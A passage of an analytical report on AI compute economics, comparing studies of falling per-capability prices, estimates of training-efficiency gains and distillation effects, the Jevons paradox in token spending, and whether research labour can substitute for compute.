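Anthropic did not report how a single agent, or a vote among several, would have done with the same number of tokens. In its own analysis, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, so some of the 90.2% gain may come from more compute. Agents working in parallel can still read more sources than fit into one model's context, and can do so sooner. Anthropic recommended multi-agent systems for tasks valuable enough to justify the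 extra tokens, but considered them a poor fit for most programming, where fewer parts can run in parallel.

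## Industry figures on price, efficiency and compute

If synthetic data and model-to-model interaction were replacing compute across the industry, any given capability would get cheaper, and leading developers could keep improving their models without buying many more chips. The price of a given capability has fallen fast, but running the best available model has become more expensive.

This is roughly what a constant or shrinking saving would produce, but a growing saving could produce it too, because a developer that gets more from each unit of compute has a reason to buy more. Industry figures also combine the effects of many causes. A model might match last year's best at a tenth of the price because of faster chips, a better architecture, a stronger teacher model, rewritten text or a lower profit margin. Developers publish too little for outsiders to separate these effects.

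### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices with token counts to calculate the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and accuracy. Among these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on science questions and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. For fixing software bugs, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, but there were so few models that the data are also compatible with no fall.

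Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate technical progress. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. For these models, the price of reaching a given science score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2. They call the remainder algorithmic progress, which they define to include better training data and distillation, among other things, so it is closer to an upper limit on what those two methods contributed than a measurement of it.

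Even that ceiling depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value at release, the price of achieving a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the improvement in chips alone.

The cost of running the highest-scoring model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are often larger and produce longer reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, the yearly improvement among the best-value models on science questions was about half as large. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

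Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead of the best-value models. Zhu used benchmark scores to place models on a single capability scale, then estimated how list prices changed at a given capability from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price gives a fall of only 7%, because the decline came almost entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Prices at a given capability didn't fall from January to July 2026.

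A 40% fall is a factor of 1.7, far below Gundlach and colleagues' 5 to 10. Averaging over the whole market doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest models above a fixed capability level fell in price by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. The two studies also cover different months, and their capability measures may not be comparable. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the central estimate of the annual price decline went from 40% to 29%.

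Cheaper tokens don't make a task cheaper if the model writes many more of them. In August 2026, an earlier version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling for this reason. Zhu has since withdrawn that result. That version applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the data are compatible with either a rise or a fall. Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and still found that the price fell rapidly, so extra tokens haven't cancelled the savings on those tests.

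### From 3 to 60 times a year

Prices reflect the compute used to run models. Estimates of training efficiency measure how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls. The table compares four such estimates, including one from 2024 by Ho and others that later work often uses as its starting point. Their ranges are not all the same kind of interval.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
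|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, excluding distilled ones | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | All training, a personal best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number, C, for each model. They then assumed that

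C = k × ln(F) + b

If the quality of the training recipe, b, rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k), where k is the capability gained when training compute, in FLOP, grows by a factor of e. Δb is estimated at 0.297 and k at 0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 in a year.

The result is very sensitive to k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three Llama families of four models each. With Δb at 0.3, a k of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.5, and a k of 0.12 gives 12. The formula also assumes that a better recipe saves the same factor at every scale. They didn't have enough data to test this, so their figure can't be used to tell whether the saving grows, shrinks or stays constant with scale.

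Leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, and roughly 0.3 of that would have come even if training compute had stayed fixed. This suggests that better training recipes and more compute both mattered.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, fitted lines through the models that used the least training compute for their capability. Lines fitted through only a few models can give absurd results. For example, Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a more than 200-million-fold gain in training efficiency.

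Distillation may also inflate estimates of catch-up. Epoch AI's post gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT looks more than 30 times as efficient as its teacher, but it couldn't have been made without the teacher, and training both took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone.

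That can't be the whole explanation, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a fast decline. But excluding them requires knowing which models are distilled, and the dispute over copying commercial models shows how hard that can be.

Catch-up also affects how far open-weight models trail the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2024 estimates of a lag between a few months and a year. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer can match the leader's performance six months later with about 2.4 times less compute. If it falls 60-fold, the developer needs about 7.7 times less. A short lag therefore doesn't require nearly equal compute, and it doesn't show how the developer caught up.

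### Data, algorithms and scale

An Epoch AI author doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between them, yet their designs are fairly similar.

Better data could account for much of it. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that it accounts for most, because developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Better data would also explain why models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. But this evidence is indirect, and "better data" includes filtering and human-written examples as well as synthetic text.

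The other explanation is that a few changes save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI's post describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The total gain exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, mostly because of the switch to transformers and a better ratio of training text to parameters.

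Those two changes are substitutes for compute in the strongest sense under the definition of a compute multiplier, but they also make compute more valuable. If a recipe saves more compute at larger scales, measured efficiency rises each time developers build a bigger model, even without new inventions. That rise would stop if compute stopped growing.

The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. The estimate for the contribution of better data comes from other studies and was not tested in these experiments. Industry figures do not show whether the compute saving from synthetic data grows over many orders of magnitude, as the transformer's does.

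### What buyers do with a saving

If a new method halves the compute per task and customers respond by running three times as many tasks, total compute rises by half. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption.

Something similar may be happening with language models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Spending may also have grown because the models became more useful, so cheaper tokens may not be the main cause.

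By September, the price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen to 68 cents from $1.15 in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). The share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from about 53% in early August to 45%, and the top 1% of spenders cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Routing more work to cheaper models would produce this pattern, and so would price cuts. One month of lower spending does not show that demand for compute has stopped growing, especially since use can rise while spending falls if tokens get cheaper.

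### Can researchers replace compute?

Finding a better recipe also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. If more research effort could make up for fewer experiments, progress might continue on fixed hardware, particularly once AI systems can do much of the research. But if researchers and experiments are complements, extra researchers soon run out of useful work unless they also get more compute.

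Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate which is true. They model effective research effort as

F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is the work of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. How far labour can replace compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With equal weights, fixed compute and a σ of 0.5, ten times as much labour yields 1.8 times as much research, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With a σ of 2.58, the same increase in labour yields 4.6 times as much research, and a thousand times as much labour yields about 330 times as much.

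Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rose relative to the price of compute, the firms used much more compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of nearly full-sized experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra labour adds almost nothing without more experiments.

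The estimates disagree because compute got cheaper while leading models got bigger. If the price of a FLOP falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. In both estimates, firms moved spending from staff to compute. If compute is priced per FLOP, they bought more of it as it became cheaper, as one would expect if compute and staff are substitutes. If it is priced per full-size experiment, they shifted spending towards experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

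Neither estimate is solid, as both rest on 27 yearly observations from four firms. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89, which would indicate complements rather than substitutes.

The second has a more basic problem, which is that firms don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a media report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, as they acknowledge, the number of full-sized experiments a firm could run never changes. Even that year's figure is disputed, since most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments according to other reporting cited by Epoch AI. The estimates also don't separate out the compute used to generate training data, so they wouldn't show a shift towards synthetic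 data.

The size of the necessary experiments may matter more than their number. Whitfill and Wu allow that small experiments might predict the results of large ones, which would make compute less of a constraint. But researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where some methods that looked better in short runs levelled off at lower performance.

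Later models of AI-driven research haven't settled this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental, training and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside experimental and training compute to study when AI can replace human researchers. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter criticizes earlier models for ignoring growth in training compute as a source of measured efficiency gains. Its author expects compute to be a serious constraint, but perhaps less so for gains from better data. For instance, developers might improve models quickly by building better practice problems, without much larger training runs. On this view, synthetic data is one of the likelier ways for progress to continue on fixed hardware, though nobody has shown that it could.

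Whitfill and Wu quote an essay about DeepSeek and export controls by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that AI systems will eventually help build smarter ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That could hold under either estimate of σ. But if compute and labour are complements, the developer with more chips is better placed to keep the lead, and a rival couldn't overtake it with efficient methods alone.

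### Savings in training that cost more to use

A reasoning model may reach a capability with less training compute but then use more compute on every question. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning enables models to do new tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees with much of this. It also agrees that if a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, letting it do so often takes less compute than further reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

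If Ord is right, estimates based on training compute alone overstate the saving, because some of the compute has moved from training to use.

Redwood Research is less concerned about rising costs, arguing that the cost per task has gone up because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, and that ratio hasn't risen as models have improved. But the comparison is with wages, so it shows that the work is affordable. The compute used per task can still grow as tasks get longer.
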